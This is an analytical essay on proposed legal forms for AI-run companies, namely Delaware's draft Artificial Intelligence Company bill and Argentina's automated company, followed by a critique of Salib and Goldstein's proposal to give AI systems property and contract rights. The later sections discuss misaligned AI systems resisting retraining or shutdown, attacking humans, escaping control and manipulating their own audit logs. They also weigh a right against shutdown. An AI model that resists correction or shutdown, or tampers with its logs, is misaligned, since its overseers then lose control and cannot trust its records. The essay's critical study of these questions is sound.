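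Human owners would also be less liable than the proposal implies, because the holding company would itself have limited liability. Brensing replies that courts could pierce the corporate veil, but they would normally have no ground to do so against an honest owner whose AI system caused an expensive accident. The proposal also sets no minimum capital for either company.

Brensing plans to test the design with a limited company in Cyprus. The 2026 paper describes the pilot as "currently under development" and reports no business activity, so nobody has yet had to use the veto or the shutdown power.

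## Bills for AI-run companies in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware and Argentina are considering company forms designed for AI, whereas Bayern and Brensing both work with forms that legislators designed for people. Delaware's draft bill would create the "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Argentina's government wants to recognise the "automated company", which operates without employees. Neither bill had become law by the beginning of December 2026.

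Delaware's decision would matter far outside the state because so many American firms choose its law. In 2022, 68% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were incorporated there, according to the law firm Fasken's review of the proposal, *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

### Who could stop a Delaware AIC

The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee on AI agents in corporate governance after the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject. The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, formed a separate group to work out a structure. This led to a draft bill dated 2 June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). The bill would create a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that exempts approved firms from some of the usual rules. An agency could refuse an exemption from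 any rule it enforces, and criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

An AIC would have exactly one owner, called the member, which could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. The member would appoint an AI agent to run the business, while the AIC itself would own the property and make the contracts. Under the June draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. This limit is valuable because an AI agent in charge of a company's lawsuits could use them to resist being shut down. Norm Ai (2026), the company that leads the state's private partnership on the project, instead describes the AIC as able to sue at the agent's direction.

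The member could change the agent's abilities and training, read all the AIC's records and dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC lost its manager, the member would have to run it until another AI agent was appointed, which would have to happen within 30 days. An AIC would also dissolve automatically if it had no member, for instance because its owner had died or gone bankrupt. The draft therefore rules out Bayern's memberless company as an AIC. It also offers a way to handle the case Leibo and colleagues imagine, in which an AI agent outlives its owner.

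But a company's software can keep running after the company is dissolved. An AIC could keep trading for a "reasonable time" while it wound up its affairs. If it had no members left, the last member's legal representative could wind it up, but nobody would have to unless the court appointed a receiver.

Firms that apply to the sandbox would have to swear that they are technically able to terminate their AI agent. The Secretary of State, who would administer the sandbox, could suspend a firm and order its AIC dissolved without going to court first. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the firm was breaking the law, straying from its approved purpose or harming the state's interests. The firm could appeal to a committee, whose decision would be final. Outside this procedure, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's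 business court, to dissolve an AIC that was acting unlawfully or had too little capital.

Nearly all of this depends on the Secretary of State. She would chair the committee that approves firms and hears appeals against suspensions she imposes. She and the Governor would also choose six of its ten voting members and could dismiss them at will. The Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission would hold the other three seats. The administrator would have ten business days to review an application, and the committee would normally decide within 30 days of receiving it, which is a short time to assess an AI agent that will run a business.

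The state also has a financial interest in the answer. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. Patibanda-Sanchez has indicated that income from AICs is part of the reason for the proposal. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so it would take 20,000 of them to raise 1% of $2 billion. During the trial, then, the state could close any AIC with little loss of revenue, but this would become harder if AICs became common.

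The time limits offer some protection against that. The sandbox would last 30 months, each test would have to finish within 24, and the whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. Legislators could also amend or repeal the rules at any time, including for existing AICs. Parliament got much of its control over the East India Company from similar expiry dates, although it kept extending them in return for money.

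### Who would pay

The draft requires each AIC to be "adequately capitalized". The AIC must hold enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by at least a minimum amount, and it must hold that much in cash or in securities it can sell quickly. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure for it.

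As in any company with limited liability, the member would not normally owe the AIC's debts. If the AIC had enough capital when it caused the harm, a victim could not hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent. If it had too little, the victim could make that argument, but a court could still reject it.

The member would be liable, however well funded the AIC was, for using it to commit fraud or wilfully violate the law. The draft defines "wilful" to include conduct that the member should have known was illegal. The member would also be liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Members could not escape liability by ignoring what their AI agent was doing, so they would have a good reason to monitor it.

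Another provision could make the member liable for far more, because it requires the member to keep adding capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and lets a creditor enforce this duty. Suppose Maria's delivery company were an AIC with €20,000 and the injured cyclist won €150,000. The company would then owe more than it had, so Maria would apparently have to make up the difference. Read literally, the duty would largely undo the limited liability that the same draft expressly grants her. A court would probably try to read the duty more narrowly, but the legislature should clarify it before voting.

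Maria could not take part in the sandbox herself, because only companies and other organisations can apply. The member behind every AIC in the trial would therefore probably have limited liability too. Applicants must prove they have adequate capital of their own, which helps, but the draft does not require anyone to buy insurance.

### What outsiders would see

The draft requires an AIC's AI agent to record every action it takes. The AIC must report adverse events, give the administrator any records she requests, and keep its records for two years after leaving the sandbox. But the agent would write its own log, and the draft doesn't require a separate logging system or regular outside audits. Fasken cites recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated audit logs, and asks how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence.

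Fasken also describes a requirement to build limits into the AI agent, which would check each action against them before acting. The June draft contains no such requirement. The requirement may come from a later version or from the regulations that the committee would write.

The draft deals more directly with the problem of proving what a company knew or intended, on which much of the law depends. Courts usually consider what the company's staff knew and intended, but an AIC would have no staff. The draft therefore presumes that an AIC knows everything its AI agent has stored or can work out. It also presumes that the agent intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen, so the company could not defend itself by saying that software has no intentions.

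Before doing business, an AIC must give the other party the member's name and contact details, its registration number and an address for complaints. It must explain that the trial is temporary, that Delaware does not endorse it, and that the member has limited liability. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation.

An AIC in the sandbox may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. Under these definitions, AICs could deal with businesses and other organisations but not with ordinary consumers. This is an important safeguard that press coverage has largely missed, but it does not protect bystanders such as the cyclist, who would receive no warning and would have agreed to nothing. Banking is the only business the draft forbids, so a delivery company could apply, though the committee might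 refuse it.

### The argument over the AIC

Patibanda-Sanchez made the case for the AIC with John Nay, who founded Norm Ai and co-wrote the earlier proposal to make AI-run companies law-abiding. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity makes an autonomous system "legible to law", gives victims a definite target for their claims, and makes the agent's conduct traceable. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial when it was new.

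The draft would give legal claims an identifiable target, because every AIC would need a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to accept legal papers. But an ordinary company that uses AI already has an address and people in charge. WHYY's *Not putting brakes on* reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

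On liability, the draft supports her better than Hoffman suggests. Owners can already move a risky activity into a subsidiary, and Delaware does not require an ordinary LLC to hold minimum capital. The AIC would be stricter. Its main weakness is that it would be optional. An owner who disliked the capital rules could let an AI agent run an ordinary LLC, perhaps with no members if Bayern is right. The AIC would then attract careful owners and those who wanted exemptions from other rules, while careless owners would avoid it.

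Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, objects that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-run companies. He hopes officials would keep hazardous businesses out of the sandbox but sees nothing in the proposal that guarantees it. The draft partly supports his objection. It requires applicants to describe the risks to the public, but it doesn't list any activities that the committee must refuse, and it doesn't allow appeals against the committee's decisions.

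WHYY also reports unease about AI agents that have escaped test environments, including a group that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a cybersecurity test. State senator Stephanie Hansen said such incidents gave her pause. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, answered that those were technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's is a legal one: "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code." The distinction is correct, but the legal sandbox relies on technical control. A firm's sworn promise that it can terminate its agent is unreliable if the agent can escape. Norm Ai acknowledges in its own background paper that the behaviour of AI agents "may not be fully predictable".

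Norm Ai's role also deserves scrutiny because the company sells AI systems that encode law and regulation, so it could profit from a market for AI agents that must follow legal rules. The Delaware Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company or what agreements they had. A commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but legislators should know about it before they vote.

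Governor Matt Meyer defends "some loose regulation" by arguing that AI-run companies are coming anyway. According to Fasken, supporters also fear that inaction would push AI-run commerce offshore. Critics call this a false choice because existing companies run by people can use AI too. They add that people behave well partly because they have a conscience or fear losing their jobs and reputations, and that an AI manager may have no comparable motive.

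The legislature could take up the bill when it returns in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's government is openly competing to attract AI-run companies. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, predicted that AI agents would account for 90% of GDP within ten years, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. He wanted to let non-human agents form companies in Argentina so that the country could profit from being first.

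In June 2026 President Milei presented the plan in the *Financial Times* as a bill for "non-human corporations". AI agents or robots in these companies would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

The bill itself is more modest and covers automated companies in one short article. The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's draft from May, would replace Argentina's general company law. Under article 14, any type of company counts as automated if it pursues its business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its systems cause. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the same wording from the bill that entered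 the Senate around the beginning of June.

The lawyers Reuters interviewed said that such a company needed a human in charge. But researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the text sent to the Senate even allowed boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

The bill's general rules support the lawyers. Article 88 assigns a company's administration to "one or more human or juristic persons", and an AI agent is neither. Article 92 requires a juristic person serving as administrator to appoint one human being to do the job permanently. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain liable and must configure and supervise the system.

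Article 2 leaves some room for the researchers' interpretation. It lets a company's bylaws replace any rule that is not mandatory, and treats a rule as replaceable when its status is in doubt. A founder could therefore argue that article 88 is only a default, much as Bayern argues about the 90-day rule for LLCs. The argument is weak, because the duty to supervise in article 102 would make no sense in a company with nobody to carry it out. The original text required a human administrator unless the rules for a particular type of company made an exception. Milei's "non-human corporations" were companies without employees. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, compares them to supermarkets without cashiers.

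Some of the confusion comes from a second legal form in the same bill, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). The bill, as quoted by MDZ, lets a DAO operate "totally or partially" autonomously under rules in its founding document or its code. But even a DAO appears to have an administrator. In *Algocracia y DAO*, the lawyer Fossaceca explains that the administrator is responsible for harm caused by their own fraud, abuse of powers or breaches of the law.

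### What the Senate may change

The government retreated in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies and DAOs would need an identifiable person responsible for them. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* called this a 180-degree turn, though for automated companies the change looks much smaller, since the May draft already required administrators. Bullrich also said that the administration should include at least one juristic person competent to control automated systems. The competence requirement is new and useful, but a juristic person can be another company, so the final wording will need to keep the rule that a human does the work.

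A human administrator does not guarantee much supervision. The general rules do not limit how many companies one person may administer, so one person could be the nominal administrator of hundreds. Administrators are liable only if they were at fault, and article 101 protects business decisions made in good faith, with enough information and a proper procedure. An administrator who had tested an AI agent sensibly would probably not be liable if it made an expensive mistake.

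The victim would then depend on the company's own assets, which could be very small. Article 30 lets the owners choose any figure for the company's capital. The public register would hold no financial information about the company, and officials could demand its accounts only where the law says so. Delaware's draft has stricter capital rules and gives officials more access to records, but it would also keep a company's finances off the public register. However, Argentine courts could look past the company to its owners when the owners use it to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that anyone intended fraud. Under Argentina's draft, courts should do this sparingly.

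Administrators of an automated company would still be liable for their own negligence, so critics quoted in Minuto Uno's *Del código al daño real* overstate the gap when they warn that nobody would answer for the company with their own money or freedom. The critics are right that the bill lacks compulsory insurance, real-time audits and a duty to record each decision, none of which appear in Article 14.

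Much of the opposition has little to do with AI. At an August hearing covered in El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, provincial officials complained that the reform would take over provincial powers. The lawyer Eduardo Favier Dubois wanted the Senate to reject it and update the existing law instead. A dispute over company registers could therefore decide whether the proposal for automated companies passes.

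In October the bill was still before the Senate, and iProfesional cautioned that its content could change. Members of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, have a separate proposal, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. It also covers automated companies and DAOs, and has "human responsibility" in its title.

### Milei against Harari

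Milei sees the new AI-run companies as a way to attract investment. In response to his article, Yuval Harari warned that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable. Harari objects that an AI-run company would have no board member whom the law could threaten with jail, and he also disputes the lesson of the Dutch East India Company.

Harari's argument is a fair criticism of the "non-human corporations" Milei promised. It is less convincing against the bill, which keeps humans as administrators and makes them liable for negligence. His point about accountability in practice is stronger, because an administrator who supervises a fast AI agent for many companies at once may have little real control over it, and the bill does little to prevent that.

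Milei's economic case is uncertain too. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires, told Reuters she had received more than a dozen inquiries about the proposal, but the government's spokesperson said no company had yet committed to investing because of it. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, thought founders care most about chips, computing power and energy, and that the bill alone would not make Argentina an AI hub.

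### Splitting a business to avoid paying for harm

Both bills make an AI-run company pay for harm from its own assets, so how much it owns matters a great deal. Lawyers call a company thinly capitalised when it holds too little to cover the harm its business could do. Claudio Zucca's paper, whose abstract appeared on Legal Theory Blog, shows how thin capitalisation also weakens the owner's reason to prevent harm.

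Suppose a business run by AI agents has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. The owner could halve that chance by buying a safety system for $20,000 a year. The system would prevent $50,000 of expected damage a year, so it is well worth buying from society's point of view.

If the business is one company with $5 million, the owner can lose at most $5 million. Halving the risk saves the owner half of 1% of that sum, or an average of $25,000 a year, which is more than the system costs. Now suppose the owner splits the business into several companies, and an accident bankrupts only the company that caused it. The chance of an accident somewhere in the business is still 1%, but the owner has less to lose.

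| Number of companies | Assets of each | Yearly saving to the owner from the safety system | Does the owner buy it for $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| 2 | $2,500,000 | $12,500 | No |
| 100 | $50,000 | $250 | No |

The public faces twice the risk after the split, and a victim can claim far less. Even splitting the business in two is enough to change the owner's decision.

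Delaware's tax of $1,000 per AIC would discourage an owner from creating a hundred of them, because the $100,000 a year in tax would be more than the owner could save. But the tax on two would be only $2,000. Counting tax, the safety system and expected losses, the owner would pay $46,000 a year with one AIC and $27,000 with two.

Inside the sandbox, the committee could refuse to approve the second company. The duty to add capital might also defeat the scheme, if courts enforced it literally and the member had money. Neither protection is secure if the AIC later becomes available to everyone. Zucca recommends adding up the liabilities of AICs that belong to the same owner, but the draft has no such rule and tests each AIC's capital separately.

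Shared defects make the companies harder to insure. Suppose that each of 100 companies has a 1% chance a year of doing $100,000 of damage. If their faults are unrelated, about one company a year will cause harm on average, so an insurer that charged each company $1,000 would collect roughly what it had to pay out. But if the danger is a flaw in a model that all the companies run on, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and face $10 million in claims in about one year in a hundred.

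Capital rules copied from insurance would not necessarily help. Zucca cites a standard under which a firm must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but the worst one in 200. If a flaw were likely to cause a disaster once in 300 years, the firm would not have to hold capital for that disaster, and preventing it would not reduce the capital required.

The owner of an AIC usually cannot repair the AI model, but the model's developer can. Zucca calculates that developers would take the right amount of care only if they bore nearly all the losses that the companies using their models could not pay. If nobody could observe a developer's safety work, the developer would have to pay for all the harm caused by defects in its model. By comparison, banks that bundle loans and sell them to investors must keep only 5% of the risk.

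Liability on that scale would be hard on a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because it could not monitor users or charge them for the risk, and it might stop publishing. But some developer liability seems necessary, because capital rules for each company cannot deal with a defect that all the companies share. Delaware's draft and Argentina's article 14 both leave developers' liability to ordinary law, and Zucca estimates that developers pay for only a small fraction of the harm under that law.

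## The proposal to give AI systems contract and property rights

Under the Delaware and Argentine bills, every AI-run company would still have an owner or administrator. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving private-law rights to the AI system itself. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think these rights would make capable AI systems less likely to attack people. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer.

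The proposal would greatly reduce human control, because an owner could no longer freely retrain an AI system with these rights, decide what it works on or shut it down. In *44*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) put many objections to Salib, who conceded several and said the proposal was not "one weird trick that solves AI risk".

### Why each side attacks

The argument concerns AI systems that are at least partly misaligned and can plan around what others will do. These systems also have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by fighting humans. The argument leaves out weaker systems, which people can switch off, and much stronger ones, which no law would restrain. Salib and Goldstein put the AI systems of early 2026 in the weaker group.

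In their account, conflict begins with an ordinary business decision. An AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to retrain or delete it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Because the system is the owner's property, the police and the courts would side with the owner, and a system that resists must expect to fight the state as well as the company.

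Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
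| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans expect the AIs to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they expect the AIs to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking gets them more in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and end up with a total of 2,000, when they could have had 6,000 if both had ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

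The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If it were worth only 2,500, each side would do better to ignore a peaceful opponent than to attack, and peace could hold without new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it does not show that conflict is likely.

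### Why threats and a right against shutdown fall short

A legislature could instead forbid AI systems to harm people and punish those that disobey. Salib and Goldstein think the threat of punishment would not deter a misaligned system, because such a system already expects its owner to delete it.

The threat would work better if the owner could promise to keep a well-behaved system running, since the system would then have something to lose. But under current law an AI system is property, so its owner can break any promise to it at will.

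Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a right against needless shutdown, deletion or retraining, similar to the laws that protect animals from cruelty. An AI's owner could still make it work full time for the owner's benefit. In their example, when humans exploit AIs that obey, this right shifts 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs, leaving the humans with 3,500 and the AIs with 1,500. The AIs then get more by obeying than by attacking (1,000), and the humans get more by exploiting the AIs than by leaving them alone (3,000).

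This peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides. The peace also lasts only as long as humans keep exploiting the AIs, because if humans became kinder and left them alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

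The right is not credible either. It protects AIs only by making humans worse off, so humans have a reason to revoke it. AIs that foresee this will attack first. The problem gets worse if AIs are growing stronger, because humans would rather fight before they lose their advantage.

### How repeated trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts rather than sign a peace treaty. Humans might sell an AI system some computing power, for example, and receive a vaccine in return. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. A peace treaty could not solve the problem, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it.

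Contract law makes such a bargain safe by making cheating less rewarding than honest trade. In the proposal's example, honest trade is worth 3 to each side and no trade is worth 1. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 if the seller cannot sue, but only 2 if the seller can, so the buyer does better to pay. The AI system also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue for damage as well, because otherwise its trading partners could threaten it instead of offering to trade.

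A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas they can fight only once. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

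With these rights, trading becomes the best response to an opponent who trades, but attacking is still the best response to one who attacks. The rights therefore make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because each side must also believe that the other will choose peace.

The condition for peace is easy to write down. Let *T* be the gain from one round of trade. Let *d*, a number below 1, be the weight a player gives to each round compared with the one before. It is lower if the player is impatient or thinks that trade might end. All future trade is then worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Let *A* be the expected gain from attacking now, after allowing for the costs of war and the chance of losing. Peace can hold while

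*T*/(1 − *d*) > *A*.

Salib and Goldstein leave out *d* and write that including it would generally just require more rounds of trade, which is too optimistic. In their example, *T* is 3 and future trade must be worth more than 5,000, so *d* must be above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, all future trade is worth only 3,000, however many rounds there are. Raising *T* to 10 with the same *d* would solve the problem, because future trade would then be worth 10,000. The argument therefore holds only if trade is either very valuable or very secure, which the model cannot establish.

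The model also assumes that an attacker loses its earlier earnings. An AI system that had earned 4,000 from trade and then attacked would finish with 5,000, not 9,000. A real attacker would presumably keep those earnings, so only the loss of future trade would deter it.

Whether an attacker keeps its earlier earnings matters a great deal if trade has a known end. The paper's appendix describes a game of three rounds in which steady cooperation earns 12 and an attack earns 10. If the attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would get 18 by attacking in the third. Salib and Goldstein accept elsewhere that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. Salib also told Filan that some of the model's simplifications, such as having only two players and no discounting, will be false in the real world.

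### The evidence from trade among humans

Salib and Goldstein support the model with research on human conflict. They cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. They also cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment they cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

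This is reasonable evidence that trade can calm relations between groups of people. But the studies of states mostly report correlations, and countries may trade more because they are already at peace. The experiment deals with that problem, but it measured votes and attitudes, not violence. There are also well-known exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914.

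The evidence is much weaker for AI systems, because in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could copy itself or expect to soon stop needing the other. Trials of AI agents as traders test more directly whether AI systems respond to such incentives.

### What humans could sell

Trade can keep the peace only if humans have something that AI systems want. At first, humans could sell land, computers and other resources, but once the AIs had bought what they needed, humans would have to sell their labor.

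Salib and Goldstein expect humans to keep an absolute advantage over AI systems for a while, meaning that humans will still be better at some tasks, perhaps those that need delicate hands. They think this advantage will probably run out, so they base their case for lasting trade on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would.

Their example is Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 in legal fees by doing it herself, so she hires Betty.

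An AI system might hire humans for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose main goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but each hour of computing spent on maintenance would be an hour not spent finding primes. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a use for that hour, so it might pay humans to do the maintenance.

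The proposal works only if humans do not use up the resource that the AI system lacks. Suppose a robot needs one unit of electricity to clean a server rack, while a human needs three, counting food and heating. An AI system short of electricity will use the robot, but one short of chips may hire the human, who needs none. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is the scarce resource, the AI system would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

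Filan objected that even if comparative advantage kept humans and AI systems trading, human wages could be too low to live on. Filan added that an advanced AI system might find it too much trouble to explain a job to a human. Salib agreed that both could happen and wanted more research on when they would.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They argue that a more powerful AI system generally has more to gain from hiring humans, because its own time is worth more. But a more powerful system also finishes the job faster. If Alice could do her own taxes in a minute, Betty could not charge her $300 to do them. Likewise, if an hour of computing becomes ten times as valuable and the maintenance takes a hundredth of the time, doing the work itself costs the AI system a tenth of what it did before, so the most it would pay a human also falls to a tenth.

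Some people could also do well while others earned nothing. The model treats humans as a single player, so it does not distinguish the owner of a data centre from a cleaner who works there.

Peace today depends mostly on what humans and AI systems expect of the future. Salib told Filan that it must not be obvious that humans will soon have nothing to offer. Filan wondered if it would then be better not to find out whether that is true.

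### If the AI system becomes stronger

Filan also pointed out that AI systems will probably improve faster than people. If both sides can see that AIs will one day be strong enough to take everything, each has a reason to strike first. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this, and accepted that conflict would probably start now if both sides could foresee an end to useful trade.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system could be strong enough to win a war and still prefer to trade, because wars are expensive. Salib's example in the interview is the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources but buys its coffee. The East India Company, however, traded in India for well over a century and then took control of Bengal's taxes once it was strong enough.

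Even if war can be avoided, the resulting peace may not be good for humans. In one of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. Both sides still prefer a peaceful deal, but it will leave humans with between 8% and 28%, so humans could lose most of what they have even if there is no war.

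If humans foresee losing bargaining power, they may prefer to fight while the odds are even and they can still expect 40% of today's resources. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade prevents this because it makes both sides richer. That is true only if wealth grows faster than humans lose bargaining power. For a 28% share to be worth as much as 40% of today's resources, total wealth would have to grow by about 43%. For an 8% share, it would have to grow to five times its current size.

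They suggest two ways to preserve the balance. The law could forbid AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight or from buying weapons, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Humans could also prepare deterrents, such as a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. These measures would be useful, but AI systems might be better at hiding violations than people are at detecting them.

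Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could make things worse if an AI system used its wealth to become too strong to resist. They consider this risk worth taking because conflict without rights is "practically assured" in their model. But they also cite a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of humans losing control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similar result, at about 19%. The survey question was broader, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. Still, if conflict without rights is far from certain, giving an AI system the means to grow rich could increase the total danger.

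Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize offers another reason for a strong AI system to leave humans alone, one that does not depend on humans being useful workers. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system and would not kill or rob humans, because that would undermine it. But AIs might be able to protect one another's property while taking humans' property, just as the East India Company's shareholders had secure property in London while their company ruled Bengal.

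### Whether courts would matter

Some scholars of international relations think that states obey international law only when it suits them, and the same might be true of humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer that the people who would deal with AI systems already live under domestic law. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute to enforce an AI system's contract, even if doing so would be wise. Even if rights could not change what each side stands to gain, granting them could show AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

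Filan suggested that reputation might do much to enforce contracts without courts, as when a customer complains publicly about an airline. Salib replied that reputation works best among people who deal with one another often, while large contracts between strangers need stronger enforcement. Today, an AI system's owner could legally empty any digital wallet the system had.

Even if humans have reason to keep their side of a contract, the AI system must also have reason to obey the court. Salib compares its position to that of Jeff Bezos, who could try to steal the money in Amazon's accounts and flee to Russia, but gains more from continued access to the market. By the same reasoning, a court order would restrain an AI system only while it valued future trade. Courts can therefore help maintain a bargain that both sides want, but they offer little protection once the AI system no longer wants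 it.

They would also struggle with work that nobody can check. Filan asked about a vaccine that works at first and kills people five years later. Salib pointed out that the time limit for suing usually starts when the victim discovers the injury, or reasonably could have. That rule works against a careless manufacturer, but it would not deter an AI system that expected the vaccine to kill everyone who might sue.

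### Wealth and political power

An AI system that can own property may also be able to buy influence. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. They note that foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship can have secure contract and property rights without full political rights, because taxing them heavily would destroy the benefits of trade. They also suggest that the law could forbid AI systems from investing in political influence.

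Such a ban would be valuable but hard to maintain. Denying AI systems the vote would not be enough either, since the East India Company won favours with loans and bribes.

Salib and Goldstein are firmer in opposing some other rights. They reject a right for AI systems to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance, and a right to reproduce, because a system can copy itself almost instantly. They also oppose broad privacy rights, since people need to know what AI systems can do. If AI systems lacked broad privacy rights, humans could keep much of their ability to see what the systems are doing, even though they would lose much of their ability to correct them under the proposal.

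### What owners would give up

In the interview, Salib acknowledged that the rights would limit AI companies' control over their systems. An AI system could not make meaningful bargains if its owner could direct all its time or switch it off for dealing with someone else, so it would need something like a human's protection against wrongful death. Society could still turn a system off as an extreme punishment, but a company could not do so because it had built a better one.

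Safety testing would become harder too. Salib told Filan he thought developers could still test AI systems before releasing them, and that a system with worrying results might face stricter reporting duties. But if failing a test led to deletion or retraining, the system would have the same reason to resist as it has today. Salib said he was not sure what to do about a system that turned out to value human suffering. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because a dangerous defect is the best reason for a developer to want the power to retrain or delete a system.

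Salib would also shift much of the liability for an AI system's actions from the developer to the system itself, because the developer would no longer control it. A developer that had trained the system negligently could still be liable. A new system might own too little to compensate its victims, but Salib argues that the law need not let it go bankrupt, so it could pay them from future earnings. That would help only if the system later earned enough.

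Filan doubted that companies would spend heavily on AI systems they would then have to set free. This might be an advantage for people who want AI development to slow down. Salib suggested that a system could owe its developer perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times their money. But he agreed that such a charge would reduce the gains from trade. In the condition for peace, the charge lowers *T* and makes an attack more tempting.

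### When the rights would begin

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems reach moderate power, and would rather be too early than too late. Humans can make weak systems work for nothing, so paying them would be a sacrifice that stronger systems might take as a sign that humans intend to cooperate. They see little danger in being early, because weak systems would remain easy to control.

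The best objection they can think of is that, once AI systems had rights and were part of everyday life, people might no longer be able to agree to remove them. They reply that if AI systems did something terrifying, people would unite against them, and the rights would probably not prevent this.

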